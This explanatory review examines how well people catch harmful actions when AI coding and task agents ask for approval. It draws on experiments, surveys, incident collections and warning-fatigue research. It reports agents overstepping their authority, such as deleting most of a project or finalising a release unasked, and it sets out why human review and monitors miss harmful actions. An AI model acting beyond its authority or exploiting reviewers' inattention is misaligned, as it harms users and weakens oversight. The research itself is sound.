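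Software could require this kind of detail. *LAP* (2026) proposes a way for research agents to control laboratory instruments. The system turns a goal written in ordinary language into a proposed task and returns it with the settings filled in and checked against their limits. If it cannot work out a setting, it returns a question with the available options. Nothing runs at this stage, and a separate check tests the settings again when the research agent submits the task. A similar form for deleting branches would have a space for the location. The agent might still fill in "server" by mistake, but the principal could see that entry.

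A restatement that nobody else reads is much less likely to help. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, had three models continue simulated bank customers' requests, with and without an instruction to identify the authorised goal and the applicable requirements before acting. The instruction left the models' pattern of rule-breaking largely unchanged. The comparison covered only 72 runs from four starting points, but the result is not surprising, because a model that has misread a task can restate its misreading without noticing the error.

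## How often do people catch a harmful action when an agent asks for approval?

People catch about half to two-thirds of harmful actions in studies where such actions are common, and far fewer when one appears among routine requests. In the largest experiment, published by Anthropic in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers each received one request to run a clearly dangerous command, and 143 (13.6%) refused. An automatic reviewer, a separate AI model that decides in place of a person, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the reviewer, and the experiment has some important gaps. In independent studies, people caught a higher share of harmful actions but still often approved or overlooked things they should have stopped.

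### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to show a dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

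Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the harmful command, a catch rate (the share of harmful actions that a checker stops) of 13.6%. With this many testers, chance alone could move that figure by only about two percentage points either way. The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the commands, including 800 that the testers approved, and allowed 6 that the testers refused. Both caught 137 commands, and neither caught 110.

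| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table shows that these testers would have added little as a second check. If a person had looked at every command the reviewer allowed, they would have caught 6 of the 116 harmful ones, raising the combined catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, the testers would have caught about 16 (13.6%). The testers and the reviewer apparently tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because some looked harmless to both. However, Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used, and a few unusual ones could account for the overlap.

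Adding a person as the second check could also lower the catch rate. If the reviewer passed each blocked command to a person for the final decision, and that person behaved like the testers, they would approve 800 of the 937 commands, and the combined catch rate would fall to 13%. Real users would probably do better because the block would warn them, but people do not always heed warnings. In *Coding With "Enemy"*, a study of more than 100 developers who each worked with an agent for about five hours, 94% failed to detect harmful code from the agent. In a group with a safety monitor, 56% accepted the code despite the monitor's warnings.

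The testers also did worse later in a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. The reviewer's rate stayed flat. Fatigue and habit may explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late groups were different people. The comparison is fair if the timing was random, but if it depended on how many requests a tester got through, the late group would tend to include more of the people who clicked fastest. Anthropic does not say how it chose the timing or how many testers were in each group. The overall refusal rate of 13.6% is much closer to 17% than to 5%, so the late group was probably fairly small.

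### How far to trust the 13.6%

The testers had little reason to protect the files they were working on. A developer whose own database is at risk would probably read more carefully, so the rate in real work may be higher than 13.6%. But the testers may also have been more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them. Having little at stake seems likely to have had the larger effect, since they did not know that their answers to approval requests mattered, though the experiment cannot confirm this.

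Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the automatic reviewer the default for most users. It also tested the reviewer on clearly dangerous commands, which should be easiest to catch. An earlier Anthropic test may be a better guide to how the reviewer performs in real work. It used 52 real actions in which Anthropic's agents had gone further than the user wanted. The reviewer missed about 9 of these (17%), which is consistent with a true miss rate of about 8% to 30%. People had already noticed all 52 actions, because an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them afterwards, so the test can't fairly compare the reviewer with human review.

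In the same article, Anthropic wrote that switching to the reviewer was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checks every action by hand. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is reasonable for careful people, but few of the testers seem to have been careful enough to benefit.

The most serious omission is the testers' false alarm rate, the share of harmless actions they refused. Without it, the 13.6% catch rate does not show how well they recognised danger. A tester who refused one request in seven at random, without reading any, would have caught about the same share of harmful actions. Anthropic does have a false alarm figure for the reviewer, which blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' ordinary work in the earlier test.

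Claude Code users refuse 3% of the requests they see, nearly all of which are presumably harmless, so that figure can roughly stand in for the testers' unknown refusal rate for harmless requests. If the testers' rate was also 3%, they were four or five times as likely to refuse a dangerous request as a harmless one, so some of them must have been reading the requests. After 50 requests, though, they refused 5% of dangerous ones, only slightly more than the assumed 3% for harmless ones.

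### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of requests, then reported 97% in August 2026. Many people may approve by reflex, as the company suggests, but careful users would also have a high approval rate if agents rarely proposed anything harmful. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect checker would approve 99.9% of all requests.

The approval rate is 1 − [*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*], where *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* is the catch rate and *f* is the false alarm rate. Suppose again that one request in 1,000 is harmful. A user who catches 13.6% of harmful actions and refuses 3% of harmless ones will approve 97.0% of requests, and so will a user who catches every harmful action and refuses 2.9% of harmless ones. When harmful requests are this rare, the approval rate is almost useless for judging whether people catch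 them.

The rise from 93% to 97% is hard to interpret for the same reason. People may have become less attentive, but agents may also have become better at proposing acceptable actions. The mix of users may also have changed, since people can switch to the automatic reviewer or turn requests off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with approval requests switched off, and the approval rate excludes those sessions.

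### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had opted in to sharing their data. An AI model graded each session on how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the ten-point harm scale, a 7 meant harm such as deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained unrequested harm at that level or above, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

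These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so a lower share doesn't necessarily mean a safer mode. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each mode contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic does not report how many sessions there were or how many its systems flagged. Sessions with the automatic reviewer tend to run longer, which could give the systems more reasons to flag them.

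Users also chose their own mode. Those with the most at stake may have preferred manual approval, which Anthropic recommends for high-stakes systems, and mistakes in those systems would be rated more severe. Longer automatic sessions would have the opposite effect, because an agent that does more has more chances to cause harm.

Even if the two groups were comparable, some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from actions that nobody had to approve. About half of the people who use Claude Code from the command line have written a rule that lets certain commands run without a request. In manual mode, a harmful command covered by such a rule runs without anyone being asked. The automatic reviewer's mode ignores the broadest of these rules and checks the commands they cover. The gap between 6.3% and 2.4% could therefore reflect missing requests as well as careless approvals, so it is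 weaker evidence about people's attention than the experiment with paid testers.

### When harmful requests are common

Independent experiments have found much higher catch rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. In one group, 34 people had to approve or refuse each of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks they had given the agent, and seven went beyond those tasks, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

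The participants refused 59.6% of the unnecessary actions and 5.9% of the necessary ones, so they could tell the difference. Refusals also depended on the action. Only 4 of the 34 participants stopped the agent from calling the airport to confirm a flight, whereas 27 stopped it from announcing publicly that they were travelling. Without the airport call, the share of unnecessary actions refused rises to 67.6%.

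Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Someone who lets an agent add $12 of travel insurance may have decided they want it, and most people would not mind a call to the airport. Yan's figures measure how often people hold an agent to its original task, which is different from recognising a dangerous command. The participants also had no real money or messages at risk.

Another 44 people in the same experiment had help from an AI model, which allowed eight of the necessary actions and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. The participants refused 53.9% of those seven, slightly less than the people who judged all 18 actions. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that fewer requests made people more careful. The session was short, however, so the people who judged all 18 may not have had time to get tired.

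A browser game provides far more decisions, though under less realistic conditions. According to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players racing a clock made 409,000 decisions about whether to approve a coding agent's commands, and caught 66.3% of the threats on average. They missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, but 35.0% of those that went beyond the task, such as by reading stored passwords.

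Many players caught threats partly by refusing many safe commands. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Players refused 45% of the time when the agent asked to delete files that the project could regenerate. Real users who refused that often would get little work out of their agents.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared four approval screens. People who saw a conventional request refused 45% of unsafe actions, and people who saw more informative screens refused more. The table lists the 45% figure with the others.

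| Study | Share of requests that were harmful | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One request per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan, every action checked by a person | 39% | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| scalex.dev | About 34% | 66.3% | No overall figure |
| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* | 50% | 45.0% | 8.3% |

The frequency of harmful requests is a plausible cause of the difference, but the table cannot show that it was the cause, because the studies also used different people, actions and screens. The game's players were told to look for threats, and about a third of the commands they saw were threats. They stopped 88% of the obviously destructive ones. Anthropic's testers had no particular reason to expect danger, and they approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw. If the two groups knew roughly as much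 about commands, the testers probably approved these mainly because they were not looking closely, rather than because they could not recognise the danger.

Anthropic's experiment is closer to ordinary work in this respect, because real agents rarely propose disastrous actions. When harmful actions are rare, even a modest false alarm rate produces many needless refusals. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, a person with the catch and false alarm rates from Yan's study would refuse about 60 of the 1,000, about 59 of them harmless.

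*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes people supervising agents on web pages designed to manipulate visitors. They tended to accept the agent's choices without much thought, but almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked them to, such as before placing an order. An order is easy to understand, and an agent that asks only at such moments does not ask very often. Overall, supervision helped people avoid the manipulation, but they focused so much on the agent's actions that they noticed less of the manipulation themselves.

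### Noticing mistakes in an agent's work

Other studies have tested whether people notice that an agent has gone wrong when no approval request alerts them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, to do with agents that the researchers had compromised. Afterwards, they asked the participants whether they had noticed anything unusual.

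Only 8.6% of people noticed something when the system displayed a single warning at the start, compared with 20.0% with a constant reminder and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the work. These rates overstate how many people noticed, because they include those who answered "unsure". 2.7% correctly identified the problem. The researchers counted answers to questions rather than refusals, so the results don't measure how often people stopped a harmful action. The paper also gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, which makes the comparison between warnings less reliable.

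Before the tasks, 75.3% of participants said they were confident they could spot problems with AI. The more confident participants did no better than the rest, and neither did technical professionals.

Programmers are similarly overconfident about code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers short tasks to complete with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not detect. The researchers told the programmers in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions, but the programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 of these defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

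In this study, programmers who called themselves advanced fixed 57% of the hidden defects, compared with 17% for beginners. Those who used AI agents frequently did no better than the rest. Overall, the programmers fixed 28% of the defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done, but their confidence barely changed.

A visible failure may make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. When a task with a hidden defect came right after a task whose tests had failed, the programmers fixed 12 of 24 defects. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty, but those 11 attempts came from only six people.

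People can miss a third or more of errors even when checking is their only job. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 12 employees of a large technology company judged whether answers that an agent had found on the web were correct. They recognised 39%, 52% or 65% of the wrong answers, depending on how the screen summarised the agent's work. Each percentage comes from only 23 judgements, and the different screens came with different questions, so the ranking of the screens is uncertain.

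In an earlier test by the same researchers, participants asked an agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six cases, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and used an estimate instead. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three found the correct answer.

### What records of real sessions leave out

Records of everyday work could show whether people do better on their own projects, but they mainly contain problems that someone noticed. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer asked for or wanted. In most of them, the developer lost time or trust but the agent did not damage the project. Only 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse, most often because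 the agent had exceeded its authority, for example by finalising a software release without confirmation.

The records show a fix in 1,504 episodes. The agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91.49% of these and corrected itself in 2.99%. Much of this difference comes from the method of counting, so it is weak evidence that agents depend heavily on people to catch their errors. Tang and colleagues counted an episode only if the developer objected or corrected the agent at some point, which excludes errors that an agent fixed before anyone complained and errors that nobody noticed. The study therefore shows that developers catch many mistakes, but it cannot provide a catch rate.

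People's recollections have the same limitation. *Babysitting AI Agents* asked people which of 23 kinds of failure they had experienced, with 14 to 17 people judging each kind. They more often reported failures that were easy to notice. For example, 15 of 17 had encountered an agent that agreed with them too readily, but only 1 of 14 had encountered one that exposed information it should have kept private. Such exposure may be uncommon, or the people affected may never have found out.

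## Why do people stop reading approval requests?

People stop reading approval requests because the requests look alike, nearly all of them are harmless, and reading one often doesn't help them decide whether to approve it. These causes need different remedies. A new design might get the attention of someone who no longer notices the requests, but it won't help someone who can't tell what a command will do. Fatigue is not inevitable, though. In one very large study, people heeded most kinds of browser warning, and some pharmacy alerts have clearly reduced errors.

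### Seeing the same warning again

Habituation means responding less to something after meeting it repeatedly. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, measured it by scanning the brains of 15 people for about half an hour a day over five days while they rated how serious computer security warnings were. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the other half changed in colour, symbol or movement. Activity in brain areas that process images fell as the warnings repeated. People's eyes also settled on fewer points per warning, falling from an average of 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline. The decline was smaller for the warnings that changed.

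Someone who only glances at a familiar warning might still make the right decision, so the researchers also ran a field experiment. For 15 weekdays, 102 students installed and ranked three apps a day from an app store the researchers had built. The students had to reject any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos, and they passed a quiz on this rule before starting. The researchers randomly gave each student either a permission screen that always looked the same or one that kept changing. Both groups began by refusing 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the group with the fixed screen refused 55%, and the group with the changing screen refused 76%.

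The students saw fewer than five permission screens a day, or about 70 in all. In the researchers' statistical model, each fixed screen multiplied the odds of refusing a risky app by about 0.973. Over 70 screens, that multiplies the odds by about 0.15, so a student who started with odds of 8 to 1 in favour of refusing (an 89% chance) would end with odds of about 1.2 to 1 (55%).

The researchers assigned the screens at random, so the difference in design very probably caused the gap between the groups. It does not explain why refusals also fell by 11 percentage points among students whose screen kept changing. Those students may have grown used to permission screens of any kind, or they may have stopped taking the rule seriously after installing a risky app and seeing nothing bad happen.

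An agent's approval requests tend to appear in the same box with the same buttons, and only the command differs. Vance and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people clicked through a rapid series of messages, and only 14% noticed immediately when the content changed.

### Looking for something that is almost never there

People also miss things more often when those things are rare. Psychologists study this with visual search, in which people look for a target in images, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

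Signal detection theory offers two possible explanations. People may become worse at telling targets from other things, or they may demand more evidence before reporting a target. *H* is the share of targets a person reports, and *F* is the share of target-free images in which they wrongly report one. The function *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. The person's sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and their threshold is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

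Suppose a person misses 7% of targets and raises a false alarm on 7% of the other images. Their sensitivity is 2.95 and their threshold is 0. If they start missing 30% of targets at the same sensitivity, their false-alarm rate must fall to about 0.8%. They can still tell a weapon from an umbrella as well as before, but they now need to be surer before they say "weapon".

The evidence favours a change in threshold. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in the threshold when targets were rare, with no clear change in sensitivity. The shift was larger in studies where people learned after each image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which probably strengthens the habit of answering "nothing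 there". The size of the shift is uncertain, because smaller studies reported larger effects (a possible sign of publication bias) and the researchers could obtain data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes instead that people's minds wander more when there is rarely anything to find. With approval requests, people whose minds wander would click without reading, while people with a higher threshold would read a suspicious command and decide it is probably fine. Both seem likely. Judging a command is different from searching a picture, but the theory fits the difference between the players who expected threats and caught most of them, and Anthropic's testers, who did not expect any and caught few.

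### One harmful request in 2,000

If an agent makes 100 requests a day and one in 2,000 is harmful, its user will see a harmful request about once every 20 working days. In between, they will approve 1,999 harmless ones. Each approval brings a small reward, because the agent carries on at once and nothing goes wrong, while a refusal interrupts the work.

Someone who doesn't read approval requests can give a higher share of correct answers than someone who does. Approving everything without reading it will be right 99.95% of the time, compared with 97% for a person who reads every request, catches every harmful one and needlessly refuses 3% of the others.

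That comparison treats a needless refusal and a missed disaster as equally bad. If they were, refusing would make sense only when the request looked at least 1,999 times as likely to come from the harmful group as from the harmless one. If the disaster is 1,999 times as bad as a needless refusal, any sign that points towards harm justifies refusing. A user who has seen only harmless requests for weeks will tend to apply the first standard, even when the second is closer to correct.

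Reading also takes time. At 30 seconds per request, the user would spend 50 minutes a day reading, or nearly 17 hours for each harmful request. If they caught 60% of the harmful requests, they would spend about 28 hours for each one stopped. That is worth it if the command would have destroyed a company's customer records, but not if it would have deleted a file that takes ten minutes to restore. Skimming is therefore sometimes reasonable, though people usually can't tell how serious the harm would be until they have read the request.

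More requests can therefore make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues from a mathematical model that sending a reviewer 500 actions a day can lead to a worse outcome than sending five, if the reviewer tires. For illustration, suppose the five actions include half of all harmful ones and a fresh reviewer catches 80% of those. The reviewer then stops 40% of all harmful actions. If the 500 include every harmful action but the tired reviewer catches only 5% of them, the share stopped falls to 5%. Nobody has measured how quickly real reviewers tire in this way, so the best number of requests is unknown.

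Users also have a reason to approve their agent's requests because they want the work finished. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends separating the roles of user and overseer, so that the person overseeing an agent does not benefit when its output is approved. A principal who approves their own agent's actions always has both roles.

### Requests that reading cannot settle

Some requests would be too hard for even a rested and attentive reader to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asked Codex to replace one word in one file. Codex then asked for permission to run a dense line of code that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement, and searched the file for both words. One option was to approve the request and never be asked about that editing command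 again.

Short commands can be just as hard to judge. "python3 setup.py" runs a script called setup.py, which can do anything the user could do. "cargo build" assembles a program, including any code by strangers that the program relies on. If one of those strangers is malicious, the build could read the user's SSH key, a secret file used to log in to other computers, but the request would show only an ordinary build command. To judge either command properly, the user would have to inspect the code it runs, which is often the kind of work they wanted the agent to do.

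Phone users had a similar problem with early app permissions. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) report in *Android Permissions* that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permission screen when installing an app, both in a survey of 308 users and in a laboratory study of 25. Comprehension was also low. The two problems may reinforce each other, because people who couldn't understand one screen have little reason to read the next.

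No experiment has yet measured how much each cause contributes to careless approval of agents' actions. Measuring this would help because the causes need different fixes. Sending fewer requests gives people more time for each one, but it does not make a request to run "python3 setup.py" any clearer.

### Consent fatigue on websites

Consent fatigue is the decline in attention to consent requests as they multiply. Researchers noticed it on the web long before agents began asking for permission. *Trained to accept?* reports an experiment in which 80,000 users of an online privacy tool saw different versions of a consent request. Polite wording, and buttons that made clear the choice was voluntary, led fewer people to consent. The researchers think this is because software licences have trained people to accept anything that looks like one. A request that sounds like a real question may break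 the habit.

After European privacy law changed in May 2018, more than 60% of popular websites in Europe began showing cookie notices. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) reports that users soon tired of them, and that some installed browser extensions to block them. Its experiments, with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website, tested the design of the notices, not fatigue.

*Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) found that users accepted all cookies more than half of the time, even when the notice didn't push them to. When the researchers put an option behind extra clicks, users shifted strongly towards whatever was easier to reach. A person's choice is weak evidence of what they want if one more click can change it.

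### Overridden drug alerts

Hospital software warns clinicians about problems such as allergies and dangerous drug combinations, and they dismiss most of these warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. But when experts checked the overrides, they judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate. For example, a doctor might override an allergy alert because the patient has already taken the drug safely. A high override rate can therefore mean that the alerts are poor. Similarly, people may approve most of an agent's requests because the requests are harmless.

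*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examines why clinicians stop responding to reminders. It draws on the records of 112 clinicians in and around New York, who typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year about matters such as vaccinations and accepted about a fifth of them. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no clear difference.

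Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found no decline over the months in how often clinicians accepted them, which is evidence against simple habituation as the cause. However, another study they cite found that responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. In a clinic, the number of alerts and the share of useless ones may matter more than familiarity, although Ancker and colleagues' study was observational.

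### Warnings that people heeded

Browser warnings are the best evidence that fatigue isn't inevitable. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt studied how people responded in more than 25 million real encounters with Firefox and Chrome warnings. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and fake websites, and a quarter of Chrome's. For warnings about insecure connections, the rates were a third in Firefox and about 70% in Chrome. Except for Chrome's insecure-connection warnings, people heeded the warnings much more often than earlier research had suggested.

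A browser shows these warnings only when it finds a specific reason for suspicion, and the user can usually go to another website instead. An approval request often appears because an action belongs to a broad category, such as running a command, and refusing it may stop the task. These differences probably explain part of the better result, though Akhawe and Felt did not compare browser warnings with approval requests.

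Alerts have also worked in pharmacies. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts* (Ojeleye, Avery and colleagues, 2013) reviewed five American studies, and errors or harm fell in all of them. In one randomised trial, an alert warned pharmacists when a drug or dose was unsuitable for a patient with weak kidneys. Such errors occurred in 33% of targeted prescriptions with the alert and 49% without it. In another, pharmacists gave potentially harmful drugs to 2.9% of pregnant women with an alert and 5.5% without one.

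In four of the five studies, the software withheld the prescription label when it raised an alert, so the pharmacist could not carry on out of habit. The accuracy of the alerts also mattered. False alarms led researchers to end the pregnancy trial early. In the kidney trial, the share of alerts that were false fell from 32% at first to 0.5% one year after the researchers set a separate limit for each drug.

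### How users escape an agent's requests

Many users stop the requests from appearing. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the checks off. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of command-line users had written standing permissions for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 62% of users had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or had used the mode that skips approval.

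Some of the standing permissions are very broad. Anthropic says that 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any command that starts a programming language such as Python. The second permission is nearly as broad, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote a rule. Depending on which is true, between about a quarter and a half of all users have in effect approved almost everything in advance.

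Switching off requests can be sensible when the agent works in a controlled or isolated environment, where it can do little damage. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of practitioners were more willing to grant permission in such an environment. Anthropic's figures do not show how many of the sessions without checks took place in one.

### 290 reports of damaged and leaked files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet caused harm. Users could not fully recover in 40% of the cases where the outcome was known.

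The researchers judged that the way users reviewed actions had contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request lacked information the user needed to decide. At least six cases involved both. Failures in the agent's model contributed to 168 of the 290 cases, and failures in the software around it, such as filters that missed a dangerous command, contributed to 218.

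Automatic approval featured in 28% of the reports. That does not show it is more dangerous than reviewing each action, because nobody knows what share of all agent work ran without review. If that share was also about a quarter, as it now is for Claude Code sessions, 28% would be about what we would expect if automatic approval added no danger. People also tend to report spectacular losses and may never notice a stolen password.

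In individual cases, users removed a safeguard because it got in the way of their work. One user of Cursor, another coding agent, turned off its deletion protection so it could delete some duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Other agents ran commands inside a sandbox, which limits the files a command can reach. When the sandbox blocked legitimate work, the software offered to run the command again outside it. Zhong and colleagues found that these repeated offers led users to disable the sandbox altogether.

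### Habit, pressure or trust?

Someone who has approved the same kind of request a hundred times may stop reading because they trust the agent, are tired or are running late. Salerno and colleagues found all three reasons among software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, so the true rates of skimming and default approval are probably higher.

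One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking similar and "after that, I stopped caring." Another said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. A third, with three hours to deliver something, would read nothing and test the result afterwards. Among those surveyed, however, 57.0% were more willing to grant permission when experience or reputation led them to trust the tool, and 31.8% watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable.

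*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes evidence from Anthropic that also supports the idea that trust is part of the explanation. Experienced users let agents act without approval more often, but also interrupt them more often. They may be watching the work as a whole instead of checking each step. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary.

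The difference matters for software that learns from past approvals when to stop asking. If a user has approved 50 deletions because of a deadline, the software could conclude that the user wants deletions to go ahead without review. Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approval alone should not count as evidence that the user wants this.

### What is an uninformed yes worth?

A patient's signature on a consent form means little if nobody explained the operation. Similarly, a user who approves "python3 setup.py" has at most agreed to take a chance on the script, not consented to whatever it does. If it leaks their passwords, it would be unfair to treat the click as their decision, because the request didn't give them the information they needed to make one. A user who skips a clear warning that a command will erase a database bears more of the blame, but a designer who showed them 100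 needless requests that day shares it.

People may reasonably delegate decisions instead of approving each one. Someone who hires an accountant does not approve each entry in a tax return, and would not understand many of them. They consent to the arrangement, and that consent can be well informed if they know what the accountant has access to, how often accountants make serious mistakes, and who will correct them. A developer who lets an agent work freely on a copy of a project, without access to secrets, has made a similar decision, and may have exercised more judgement than someone who clicks yes to every request.

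Yan's experiment suggests that people find it difficult to say in advance what they are willing to delegate to an agent. Some participants wrote rules for what the agent could do, while others judged each action. In an initial sample, the rules and any later approvals stopped 25 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than judging each action did. Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 10 to 40 points, but the result was similar after Yan added more people to the group. According to Salerno and colleagues' account of the experiment, participants set most of the rules to "ask", which returned the decisions to them as requests. They then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40.3% among people who judged every action. The two groups did not judge the same mix of actions, so writing rules may not have made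 anyone more lenient.

Delegation also covers only what the user has the right to risk. A developer can accept that an agent might delete the developer's own old branches, but colleagues whose work is on the same server have not agreed to any risk.

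## When should an agent ask, and when should it act?

An agent should ask when the harm its question is likely to prevent outweighs the interruption. That depends on how likely the action is to be wrong, how much damage it would do if it were, and how likely the person is to notice the error when asked. People notice fewer errors as requests multiply, so an agent that asks about everything uses up the attention the person needs for the few dangerous actions.

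### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that helped people schedule meetings. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to make an appointment, then did nothing, asked them, or opened the calendar and filled in the details. Each option has one value if the user wants an appointment and another if they don't, and its expected value is the average of the two, weighted by the probability of each case. To choose the option with the highest expected value, the program should do nothing when the probability that the user wants an appointment is below a lower threshold, ask when it is between that and an upper threshold, and act when it is above the upper one.

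An agent about to run a command faces a similar choice. Let *p* be the chance that the action is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, *q* the chance that the person stops a wrong action when asked, and *c* the cost of interrupting them. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is *pL*. If it asks, the expected loss is *c* + *p*(1 − *q*)*L*, because some wrong actions still get through. Asking is better when

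*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

If people never refuse a correct action, this rule follows from the same comparison, though Horvitz did not write it. If they sometimes refuse one, the right-hand side should also include the loss from those refusals.

Suppose one action in 1,000 is wrong, a wrong action costs $10,000, and an interruption costs $0.50 (30 seconds of a person's time at $60 an hour). The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. At that rate, asking is worth 0.001 × 0.17 × $10,000, or $1.70. After 50 or more requests, they caught about 5%, so asking is worth $0.50 and only breaks even. People who click without reading also spend less than 30 seconds, so the interruption cost *c* may be lower by then, though the request still interrupts their work.

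The person's attention also affects when the agent should do nothing. Suppose the action is worth $20 if it is right. With *q* at 17%, the agent should act without asking if the chance of error is below 0.03%, ask if it is between 0.03% and 0.23%, and do nothing if it is higher. With *q* at 5%, asking is best only if the chance of error is between 0.10% and 0.20%.

*p* is the hardest number to estimate. LookOut estimated it with a program trained on about 1,000 emails, all concerning one simple question. An agent that has misread "branches" as remote branches will estimate *p* as close to 1, even though its action is wrong. Horvitz's paper also suggests doing less when unsure, which avoids some of these guesses. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it showed the user the relevant week. An agent could similarly list the old branches and leave the deletion for later.

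### The cost to other requests

The simple rule treats each request separately, but an extra request can lower *q* for all the others. If it lowers *q* by *d*, asking pays only when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c* + *d* × (the sum of *pL* over the other requests)

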